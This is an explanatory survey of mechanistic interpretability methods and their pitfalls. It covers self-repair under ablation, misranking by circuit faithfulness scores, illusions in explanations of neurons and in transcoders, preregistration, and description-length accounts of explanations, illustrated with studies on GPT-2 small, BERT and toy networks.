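Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct token, with the drop in that logit when the head is ablated. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the other components have repaired 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

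Some of the repair needs no backup component. Before a transformer computes its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head often makes the residual stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. If S is the divisor before ablation and S′ the divisor afterwards, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

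Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0, and S/S′, the ratio of the original LayerNorm scale to the new one, is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. It would have fallen by 0.5 if the scale had stayed the same, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm accounts for perhaps 30% of the self-repair of direct effects.

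Other components compensate for an ablation by suppressing the model's prediction less. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) found that the two negative name movers account for 39% of the self-repair that follows ablation of the name movers. These heads normally suppress the name that the model is about to predict, and without the name movers they have less to suppress. Wang and colleagues had guessed that models learn to compensate because of dropout, which switches off random components during training, but *The Hydra Effect* reported compensation in models trained without dropout.

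Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent repair works by removing resistance that was there all along. They vary an important component's signal gradually, using a number λ that is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite signal. A later component's contribution to the answer then follows a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

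Suppose own is 0.2 and γ is −0.6. The later component contributes −0.4 in the normal network and 0.2 once the signal is gone. It follows the same rule throughout, although someone who compares only these two states might think that a backup has switched on. With a real switch, the contribution would stay flat until the signal fell below some level and then rise. On a task of judging statements true or false, lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well. In the IOI task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, and all seven opposed the signal.

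When researchers ablate a component alone, self-repair makes it look less important than it is. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) addresses this by looking for backups after removing the main heads. Its ranking separated backup heads from others with a score of about 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When the researchers instead removed three unrelated heads that did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

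Whether a backup head belongs in the circuit depends on the question being asked. A complete circuit must include it, because otherwise removing the name movers from both the circuit and the full network would hurt the circuit more. An account of how the model handles ordinary sentences could omit a head that does nothing on them. But if Ahmad and colleagues are right, many heads that seem to be idle backups already affect the answer on ordinary sentences by making it less likely.

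### Choosing between circuits of equal size

Researchers also use faithfulness scores to choose between candidate circuits, and automatic discovery methods use them to decide which connections to keep. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the better of two circuits gets the higher score. They suspected that it might not, because ablation changes the inputs to the components in the circuit, an effect they call context distortion. One circuit could then score higher because it works better with the replacement activations.

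They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely its output probabilities matched those of the full network. As a separate standard, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the network on 100 new prompts, always using resampling. For Greater-Than, they counted correct answers instead. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one that does worse on the new prompts has the higher faithfulness score. They compared only circuits of the same size.

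The team began with circuits from four earlier studies, on IOI, Greater-Than, docstrings and acronyms, and ten from InterpBench, a set of partly synthetic transformers with known circuits. They made variants of these circuits by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of them with others. With resampling, the score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of variants on the four language-model tasks. On Greater-Than, the rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, no better than chance, when they computed the score with zero ablation instead. Zero ablation did better than mean ablation on IOI, where the score misranked the original circuit against a variant in 3.9% of comparisons with zero ablation and 33.9% with mean ablation.

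They then compared circuits from four automatic discovery methods. ACDC tests connections one at a time and removes those that matter little. EAP uses gradients to estimate the importance of all connections at once, and EAP-IG refines this by averaging gradients over several steps between two inputs. Edge-SP trains a mask that selects connections. The table gives the results on the four language-model tasks with resampling.

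| Method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in those pairs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 |

The losses are small. On IOI, each circuit gave 300 answers to the new prompts, so one percentage point is only three answers, and some of these reversals may be due to chance. Some disagreement between the two measures is also to be expected, because a tiny change in probability can alter the answer when two options are nearly tied, while a large change may not when they are far apart. But scores based on logits or on differences in probability misranked about as many pairs, and in 144 comparisons all three scores ranked a circuit above one that was at least five points better.

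To test whether context distortion was responsible, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error appeared on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they restored the network's normal activations on some connections outside the circuits and checked whether the score now ranked the pair correctly. They tried up to 50 selections of connections on the first set of prompts and confirmed the successful ones on the second. This reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings, including 49 of the 50 that had occurred with resampling.

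Restoring most of the connections brings both circuits close to the full network, so success at that level is not very surprising. But in 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough. These results are good evidence that the replaced activations contributed to the errors, although the restored activations may also have given a circuit information it could not have computed itself.

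The better circuit is defined as the one that agrees more often with the network's answers under resampling, but a circuit can agree without containing the network's mechanism. Resampling also distorts the context. The jump to 53.4% on Greater-Than shows that zero ablation and resampling favour different circuits, which fits the findings of Miller and colleagues, but not that resampling favours the right ones. The published docstring circuit agreed with its network on only 34% of answers, fewer than the average circuit from three of the four automatic methods. Geng and colleagues accept that they have shown that faithfulness scores can fail to rank circuits by behaviour, not that they fail to identify mechanisms.

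### Confidence intervals

Most papers report a faithfulness score as a single number, although it comes from a sample of prompts. Researchers may also watch the results come in and stop when they look good, which makes an ordinary confidence interval too narrow. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes intervals that remain valid however often someone looks. The researcher first states which prompts and interventions the score should average over, and limits each individual score to between 0 and 1. After n prompts, the simplest interval extends on either side of the average by

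√(log(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

and δ is the accepted chance of error, such as 5%. The values of δₙ for all possible n add up to δ, so the chance that the true score ever falls outside the interval is at most 5%. With 2,000 prompts the margin is 0.07, compared with 0.03 for someone who fixes the number of prompts in advance and looks only once. Asiaee also uses a more complicated interval that narrows when the individual scores vary little. On IOI, it reduced the margin to about 0.005.

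Asiaee applied this to IOI circuits with 3 to 13 heads, restoring the heads' normal activations in a run on an altered prompt. Each circuit recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the logit difference. For the smallest, which contains only the three name movers, 110 prompts were enough to certify a score of at least 90%. But the name movers' normal activations already contain the right name, so restoring them brings back the answer without showing how the model worked out which name to copy.

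A precise interval also depends on every choice made in defining the score. Limiting individual scores to between 0% and 100% would change the 25% and 250% in the earlier example to 25% and 100%, which average 62.5%. In another of Asiaee's experiments, a compressed classifier of handwritten digits agreed with the original 99% of the time when each hidden unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Asiaee says that the method makes estimates reliable but cannot show that an explanation captures the right causal structure.

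### A list of components is not an algorithm

A faithfulness score doesn't depend on what a researcher believes the components do. In the XOR network that adds its inputs, the circuit containing both hidden neurons is the whole network, so it scores 100% whichever formula we think it computes. According to Miller and colleagues, researchers after causal scrubbing no longer had to explain each node, only to determine whether a given path matters for the task. Even that question may have many answers, as Méloux and colleagues found in their small XOR network.

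The 87% score for the IOI circuit also depends on computation that nobody had explained, because Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running when they tested the 26 heads. Ablating any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but ablating all of these later MLPs at once left the model unable to do the task.

Their evidence for what the heads do came from other experiments. To test whether name movers copy names, they calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the head's top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also tested what the duplicate token and induction heads pass on about "John". Patching in activations from sentences where the first mention was in a different position had at least 88% as much effect as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When the position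 stayed the same and only the repeated name changed, the effect was less than 8%. These heads therefore mainly pass on where the name first occurred, which could not be inferred from the circuit's 87% faithfulness score because the score would be the same if they passed on the name itself.

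## Prediction on new inputs and new interventions

Researchers can distinguish hypotheses that have the same faithfulness score by testing cases where their predictions differ. Predicting results that were not used to form a hypothesis is also the usual protection against overfitting, but the degree of protection depends on how much the new cases differ from the old ones. The table lists four kinds of new case, from easiest to hardest, for the hypothesis that GPT-2 small discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the remaining name.

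| New case | Example | What success makes unlikely | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh inputs of the same kind | New names in the original templates | The hypothesis fits accidents of one sample | It holds only for those templates |
| Inputs of a different kind | Sentences in which both names occur twice | The hypothesis depends on a coincidence in the templates | Another algorithm gives the same answers |
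| Interventions not used to form the hypothesis | Patching in activations from a sentence that repeats the other name | Another algorithm gives the same answers but responds differently to the patch | A rival predicts the same response, or the patch creates its own pathway |
| Failures nobody has observed | A new type of sentence on which the model should choose the wrong name | The prediction succeeded only because the model is usually right | Somebody could have guessed the failure without the hypothesis |

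Failures are hard to predict because a capable model rarely fails. GPT-2 small almost always prefers the right name in ordinary IOI sentences, so predicting that it will get one right is safe whatever you believe about the mechanism. Several well-known interpretability findings passed the easiest of these tests and failed a harder one.

### One neuron on several datasets

A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for BERT's last layer in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using about 625,000 sentences from four datasets. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences began with a date, and the top sentences from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A fresh sample of Quora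 questions would probably have supported the song hypothesis, so it would not have exposed the different patterns in the other datasets.

The team then gave annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them which sets came from neurons. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions in activation space. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

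Most of the illusion comes from how BERT arranges sentences in activation space. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction within one region therefore tend to be alike, but in different ways for different datasets.

Some directions did have a more general meaning. For 27% of the pairs of words and neurons tested, the word became steadily more or less common in the novels as the neuron's activation rose. Only 7.4% of pairs showed a steady trend in both the novels and one of the Wikipedia datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets. The advice still applies to sparse autoencoders, because the concepts they find depend on the text used to train them (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*).

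### Written explanations of neurons

In 2023 Steven Bills and others used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write short explanations of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. They then had GPT-4 use each explanation to predict the neuron's activations on ten pieces of text, five of which were known to activate the neuron strongly. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

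Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They collected sentences containing words that each explanation covered, and other sentences that activated the neuron. On average, the neuron responded to 64% of the cases its explanation covered, and the explanation covered 50% of the cases in which the neuron responded. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" responded to a sentence about Wednesday but not to one about Thursday.

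Bills's scoring method could easily miss such errors. Suppose an explanation says that a neuron responds to "2000" and "2001", but the neuron responds only to "2000". The five strongly activating texts will all contain "2000". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the five random texts have only about a 0.5% chance of revealing the mistake. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing examples from everything the explanation covered, including cases that are rare in ordinary text.

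They also tested whether the neurons had the causal role their explanations suggested. For example, they ran the model on "The year after 2023 is" but replaced selected neurons' activations with those from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. Neurons chosen for their GPT-4 explanations did little better than random neurons on most tasks, although those with explanations about numbers did somewhat better.

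Neurons chosen for their own activations on the relevant words did much better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. The interventions could therefore detect the information, but the written explanations were a poor guide to which neurons held it. The team found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. This may be because the model spreads information across many neurons, so the result is stronger evidence against claims that one neuron controls a concept than against claims that it helps to represent one.

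### Simplified networks on unfamiliar brackets

Researchers often simplify a network before interpreting it, for example by keeping only the directions along which its activations vary most. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified networks still behave like the originals on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in text with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The transformers were almost perfect on unseen arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

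The team then simplified the queries and keys that the second layer's attention head uses to compare positions, keeping only four dimensions. The simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements, but it often failed on new arrangements where the original succeeded. The simplification had kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, and lost finer distinctions needed for harder cases.

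Another simplification, which made each position attend only to its best match, erred in the opposite direction. It agreed with the original network on everything except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. Someone relying on it would have expected the original to succeed on some inputs where it actually fails. The simplified network had to predict the original's mistakes as well as its correct brackets, so generalising better, as simpler models often do, made it a worse predictor of the original.

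The team also trained larger transformers on Java code and simplified one attention head at a time. Agreement with the original model fell on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but not on more deeply nested Java. The drop was larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and keywords, probably because local context is often enough to predict a space or a keyword. For repeated words, simplifying one head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages.

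### A failure that did not happen

If we add "Mary was happy" to the usual sentence about John and Mary, both names occur twice, so a model that discards any name occurring twice should be unable to choose between them. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested GPT-2 small on 200 sentences of this kind, and it still preferred "Mary". The average logit difference was 2.118, which makes the right name about eight times as likely as the wrong one.

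Nainani and colleagues also tested sentences with a third mention of Mary. The table gives average logit differences for the full network, Wang and colleagues' proposed circuit, and a version of that circuit with connections added by Nainani and colleagues.

| Mentions of Mary | Full network | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | Not needed |
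| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

The original circuit did better than the full network because the test used mean ablation, which removed the paths that normally carry information about the second "Mary" to the duplicate token heads. The circuit could then detect only the repetition of "John", so it always suppressed "John", the wrong answer. One S-inhibition head attends about equally to both repeated names in the full network but mainly to "John" in the isolated circuit. Nainani and colleagues call this effect S2 Hacking, after the second mention of the subject. It does not occur on ordinary IOI sentences, so a faithfulness score on those sentences could not have revealed it.

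When the team searched again for a circuit on the new sentences, they found the same 26 heads. Each extra mention of Mary required ten more connections, which let the circuit detect that her name was repeated too. The claim about location therefore held, but the claim about the algorithm failed. The team chose the added connections after the original circuit had failed, so these additions accommodate the new results rather than predict them, although the same pattern of additions worked for two and three mentions.

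The rival hypothesis, that the model finds the giver and outputs the other name, does not fit either. It implies that extra mentions of Mary should have no effect, but each one lowered the logit difference. The results look more like a competition in which repeating either name counts against it. Two of the four S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John" even in the full network, which helps to explain why "Mary" usually wins. The model also does better when Mary is named first. The team traced part of this effect to an early head that favours the first name, but left the full explanation to later work.

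Wang and colleagues had used similar sentences to test a weaker prediction, which proved correct. They reasoned that a model that relies on detecting repeated names should do worse if both names are repeated. When both were repeated, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with only 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned the giver instead. The added text alone therefore did not cause the errors. This result shows that repetition matters, but not that the model discards every repeated name. Wang and colleagues also acknowledged that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

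### Inputs designed to fool a network

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) used explanations of neurons to predict an image classifier's mistakes. They described each neuron in the last convolutional layer by a logical formula, such as "water or river, and not blue", and looked at the weights connecting each neuron to the possible answers. The neuron for water that is not blue contributed strongly to "swimming hole", so turning the water in a picture blue should make that answer less likely. When they did this, the classifier changed its answer to "grotto". Another neuron contributed to "clean room" but also responded to igloos, and pasting an igloo into a corridor made the classifier answer "clean room".

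The method also worked on a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. One neuron responded to the word "nobody" and favoured the answer "contradiction". The network correctly judged that "The ladies are cooking" follows from a sentence about three women preparing a meal. When Mu and Andreas changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which may or may not be true given the first, the network answered "contradiction".

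These predictions succeeded even though the formulas fitted the neurons' activity loosely. For the image classifier, the average overlap between a neuron's active regions and the regions matching its formula was about 0.1, where 1 is a perfect match. A description can evidently miss much of what a neuron does and still identify something that affects the model's answer.

The blue water also fooled several other classifiers trained on the same pictures, which suggests that the error comes from a bias in the data, so someone who knew only the data might have predicted it. The igloo did not fool the other classifiers, so it is better evidence for the explanation of that neuron. But Mu and Andreas made these examples by hand, so the examples do not show how often such predictions succeed. They also warned against treating their explanations as causal proof.

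Researchers have since predicted failures in language models in a similar way. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which Wes Gurnee and others inspected a model's attention patterns, predicted a specific failure, and built a "visual illusion" to confirm it.

### Accurate prediction from the wrong cause

Li and colleagues' experiment shows that information from inside a network can predict its behaviour without explaining it. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string either was properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or just by comparing the counts. Strings such as ")(" distinguish the two rules, because the counts are equal but the nesting is wrong.

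The team looked for attention heads that, on familiar strings, distinguished the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. Networks with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings, but ablating the heads showed that some types suppressed the rule, so the networks followed it in spite of them. In a second experiment, on 79 language models that turned statements into questions, an attention pattern again predicted which rule a model followed, but ablation did not change the model's behaviour.

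Correlations like this are common in other sciences. Geneticists have linked red hair to differences in how painkillers work, and a doctor could use that link without believing that hair colour affects the drug. Li and colleagues accept this kind of prediction and call their aim instrumentalist, meaning that they value a hypothesis for its predictions and not for its truth. Such predictions may be enough for someone who wants to know whether a model is safe to use on unfamiliar inputs, but someone who removed those heads to change the model's behaviour would get the opposite of the intended result.

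Causal variables can be useful predictors too. Huang, Tao and colleagues (*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, 2025) tried to predict when a language model would answer correctly on five tasks, including IOI. They altered the inputs in ways that should not matter, such as replacing a dollar sign with a lira sign in a price question. For each new input, they took the activations that supposedly held the key variable and patched them into runs on familiar inputs. If the model kept giving the same answer, they predicted that its answer to the new input was right.

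This method outperformed earlier ones by an average of 13.84% on a standard measure of how well predictions separate right answers from wrong ones. The result supports the claim that the chosen activations matter for the task. It is weaker evidence for the whole proposed algorithm, because an answer may survive many patches if the model has a strong signal for it, regardless of how the model computed that signal.

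### Replacement models that take a different route

Some recent methods replace parts of a language model with components that are easier to interpret. A transcoder, for example, is a second network that predicts a layer's output from its input, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. Researchers then trace how the features affect one another and treat the result as an account of the original model.

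Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, shows how this can go wrong. The original network takes a list of numbers and removes any minus signs, using two neurons for each number:

yᵢ = max(0, xᵢ) + max(0, −xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on varied lists learned the same method. Olah then made one list, 1, 1, 1 followed by zeros, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that recognised this list and produced the whole answer at once, although the original network had memorised nothing. Training rewards a transcoder for using few features, and one memorised answer needs fewer features than three separate calculations.

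A simplified version of such a feature adds max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated list this gives 1, 1, 1, which is correct. If we raise the first number to 1.1, the original network gives 1.1, 1, 1. The feature alone gives 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, because it adds the same value to all three outputs, while the network treats the three numbers separately.

Olah therefore tried training the transcoder to match both the outputs and how each output changes with each input. This removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah does not expect an exact match to be desirable in real models, where neurons help represent several features at once and small side effects are normal. He presents the results as preliminary.

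*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a more serious case, in which no new input could reveal the error. A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature in one layer contribute directly to the outputs of all later layers. The paper uses a network built to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) in two steps, with the second layer using results from the first. The transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers on all 16 possible inputs, but it did the computation in one step, with no active features in the second layer. Training favours this shortcut because an early feature can supply several layers with little extra penalty.

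If we intervene to stop the second layer from reading the first layer's results, the original network can no longer compute the answer, but according to the transcoder's circuit this should make no difference. The team also found that cross-layer and ordinary transcoders led to different accounts of how a Gemma language model recites a software licence. One account suggested simple recall, and the other that general knowledge of grammar also contributes. Nobody knows the correct mechanism in this case, so the disagreement does not show which account is wrong.

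### Risky predictions about internals

Testing on new inputs cannot distinguish between mechanisms that always give the same outputs, such as those in the two XOR networks. The same problem could arise in larger networks, for instance if one multiplies by repeated addition and another multiplies digit by digit.

We can tell the XOR networks apart with a single intervention. We run each network on 01 but set its second hidden neuron to the activation it has on 10. In the network that adds its inputs, that neuron is 0 on both inputs, so the answer remains 1. In the network that subtracts, the intervention changes the neuron from 1 to 0, which changes the answer from 1 to 0.

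This prediction is risky, meaning it would probably fail if the hypothesis were false. Predictions about internals tend to be risky partly because they can be very specific. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so a prediction of which one's removal will do the most damage has a 1 in 144 chance of being right by luck.

Wang and colleagues' test of what the duplicate token heads pass on was risky in this sense. If the heads mainly passed on a name, changing only the name's position should have had little effect, but the effect was large. Interventions still need the usual checks, since a patch can create a pathway the network does not normally use, and two mechanisms may respond the same way to every intervention a researcher tries.

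A prediction also has to be specific enough to fail. Huang and colleagues found that more than 30% of the GPT-4 explanations contained the phrase "related to". An explanation such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" might or might not include mozzarella, so someone defending it can decide whether mozzarella counts after seeing the neuron's response. Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a formal language, such as a programming language. Lee and colleagues describe a similar problem with causal claims. A feature may affect several behaviours at once, or affect a behaviour on only some inputs. Unless researchers say beforehand which effects they expect, almost any result can seem to agree with the claim.

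### Stating predictions in advance

Preregistration means publicly recording a hypothesis, prediction and method of analysis before collecting the results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists it among the reforms that psychology adopted after many of its findings failed to replicate. *Reproducibility* (2025) explains that preregistration lets reviewers distinguish real predictions from explanations that researchers thought of afterwards. It can also make projects longer and more stressful.

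Interpretability researchers have begun to try it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) set numerical thresholds before analysing a small transformer, so that a claim that missed its threshold counted as a failure and could not be quietly weakened. The paper credits these failures with three of its most useful results. One was that a popular shortcut for estimating the effects of patches can rank them in nearly reverse order late in training, because its estimates were negatively correlated with the measured effects.

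*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a model keeps during training, lists every prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. Without the last category, a broken experiment could be counted as a success or used as an excuse. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), which examines the geometry of sparse autoencoder features, fixed its hypotheses and decision rule in advance. Its design changed once, to correct an error, before anyone had seen experimental data, and the public record includes the change.

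Stating a prediction in advance gives readers information about how the researchers reached their hypothesis, although it does not make a weak test stronger. This information matters most when readers cannot tell how many alternatives the researchers tried.

Public models make that information harder to guarantee. Anyone can download GPT-2 small and run an experiment in minutes, so a dated document does not prove that its writers had not already seen the result. Predictions about networks that do not yet exist avoid this problem. For *Natural Ungrokking*, the researchers chose the random seeds for three further training runs before starting them. When they published the paper, they had not examined the trained models, which they were keeping to test predictions already on record.

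## Description length and the free parameters of an explanation

Preregistration helps readers judge a hypothesis whose flexibility they cannot measure. Akaike's rule measures flexibility by counting adjustable parameters, but counting them is impractical for most claims about networks. The minimum description length principle instead counts bits, each of which is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

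Suppose we want to send someone a set of data. We can send a hypothesis first, and then whatever the hypothesis leaves open. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, write the total as

description length = |H| + |D:H|

where |H| is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and |D:H| is the number needed to state the data to someone who already knows it. This is a two-part code, and the principle favours the hypothesis with the smallest total. If a hypothesis gives an outcome probability p, stating that outcome takes log₂(1/p) bits. A certain outcome therefore takes no bits, a coin toss takes one, and an outcome with a probability of 1/8 takes three.

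A function with eight true-or-false inputs has 256 possible input combinations, so sending its answers without any hypothesis takes 256 bits. A lookup table of every answer fits perfectly, but stating it also takes 256 bits, so it doesn't compress anything. If the answer always equals one of the inputs, we need only three bits to say which one. If that input matches the answer only 90% of the time, we need about 120 more bits to say where it fails, for a total of about 123.

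Abudy and colleagues applied the principle to small networks that predict the next symbol in correctly nested strings of parentheses and brackets. They started from a network that does this perfectly, then made random changes and kept the networks that scored best. The table compares three ways of scoring.

| Network | Bits for the network | Bits for the training data | Total | Loss on test strings, compared with the best possible |
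|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 579 | 2,122 | 2,701 | Equal |
| Shortest description | 327 | 2,130 | 2,457 | 2% worse |
| Penalty on large weights | 1,629 | 2,010 | 3,639 | 16% worse |
| No penalty, but a limit on size | 1,757 | 1,993 | 3,750 | 13% worse |

The two largest networks fitted the training strings best and did worst on new ones, as we would expect from overfitting. But minimizing description length also replaced a perfect network with a slightly inaccurate one, because the inaccurate network took 252 fewer bits to describe and added only nine bits to the description of the data.

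### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, adapted this kind of counting to explanations of a given mechanism. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) introduced the method, which ARC calls surprise accounting, using the example of a circuit made of AND, OR and NOT gates. The top half of the circuit combines eight inputs in pairs, through seven AND or OR gates, until one value is left. The bottom half also reduces the same eight inputs to one value, and a final gate combines the two results. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values.

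The total surprise is the surprise of the explanation itself plus the surprise that remains once we have it. An explanation becomes more surprising each time something in it works out for no apparent reason.

| What we have noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
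| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so each contributes one bit of surprise. The final gate could have been an AND or an OR, so specifying that it is an OR adds one bit to the explanation. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, which reduces the surprise of each TRUE output to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits.

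The NOT gates also follow a pattern across the two halves, where each connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In each of the eight pairs of connections from the inputs, exactly one has a NOT gate. In each of the seven later pairs, either both have one or neither does. Checking all 15 pairs adds 15 bits. Because of the NOT gates on the inputs, the two halves start with opposite values, a correlation of −1. If the next pair of gates is an AND and an OR, their outputs are still opposite, but if both gates are the same, the correlation disappears. Someone who hasn't looked at those gates should expect the correlation to halve at each of the three layers, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. This raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125.

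Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Checking the seven pairs of gates adds seven bits. The bottom half is therefore exactly the negation of the top half. In a smaller version, the top half is A AND B and the bottom half is (NOT A) OR (NOT B), so one of them is always true. An OR of the two halves must output TRUE, so no surprise remains.

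When ARC added the pattern of NOT gates, the total fell by only 0.08 bits, although the full explanation depends on that pattern. A researcher who kept only the additions that clearly shortened the description might have discarded the pattern and never found the rest of the explanation.

### Why the circuit has to be part of the data

If the data are just the 256 answers, their shortest description is "always TRUE", which takes a bit or two. This is accurate and much shorter than ARC's 23-bit explanation, but it applies to every circuit that always outputs TRUE and doesn't explain why this one does. Similarly, "it outputs the indirect object" is a short description of what GPT-2 small does on most IOI sentences, but it doesn't explain why the model does it.

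To explain a mechanism, we therefore need to compress a description that includes its structure. ARC's circuit has 15 gates, each AND or OR, and 30 connections, each with or without a NOT gate, so writing it out takes 45 bits. If we know the pattern, we need to write out only the seven gates and 15 connections in the top half, which takes 22 bits. The other 23 follow from the pattern. Knowing only that the circuit always outputs TRUE doesn't determine any of the bits individually.

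ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying it in negated form, and joining the halves with an OR. ARC suggests comparing an explanation's total surprise with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. By this standard a lookup table is sometimes good enough, because there may be no shorter explanation of how a network recalls unrelated facts it has memorised.

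### Probes that pay for their own size

Researchers have applied description length to labels, activations and weights, which differ in how much of the network itself is part of the data. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, applied it to probes. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have a network's activations for some text, but only Alice knows whether each word is a noun, a verb or something else. Alice wants to send these labels to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can train a probe to predict the labels from the activations, but then Bob needs the probe too.

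One way to count the probe is to add the bits needed to send its weights, using less precision for weights whose exact values matter little. The other is to send no weights. Alice sends a small block of labels, she and the receiver train the same probe on it, and she uses that probe to encode the next block, repeating this until she has sent all the labels. If the activations are related to the labels in a simple way, the probe learns quickly and the later blocks take few bits.

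Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model, using the arbitrary labels from Hewitt and Liang's control task as a comparison. The table gives the results when the weights count towards the total.

| Layer | Accuracy, parts of speech | Accuracy, arbitrary labels | Kilobits, parts of speech | Kilobits, arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
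| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on arbitrary labels than on real grammatical labels, but the grammatical labels had the shorter description length. After training had removed unneeded neurons, the probe for grammatical labels had hidden layers of 33 and 49 neurons, while the probe for arbitrary labels had 214 and 137. Across ten probe designs at this layer, accuracy was higher on the arbitrary labels in eight, but description length was shorter for the grammatical labels in all ten.

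The comparison with a random network was less decisive. The team randomised all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 and repeated the test on a larger set of parts of speech. Encoding the labels by uniform guessing would take about 11,300 kilobits. Using activations from layer 1 reduced this to 209 kilobits in the trained network and 273 in the random one, so most of the compression did not depend on training above layer 0. On one of the seven tasks, deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the random network's second layer gave a slightly shorter total description length than the trained network's (54.3 versus 56.8 kilobits), although the block-by-block method put the trained network ahead.

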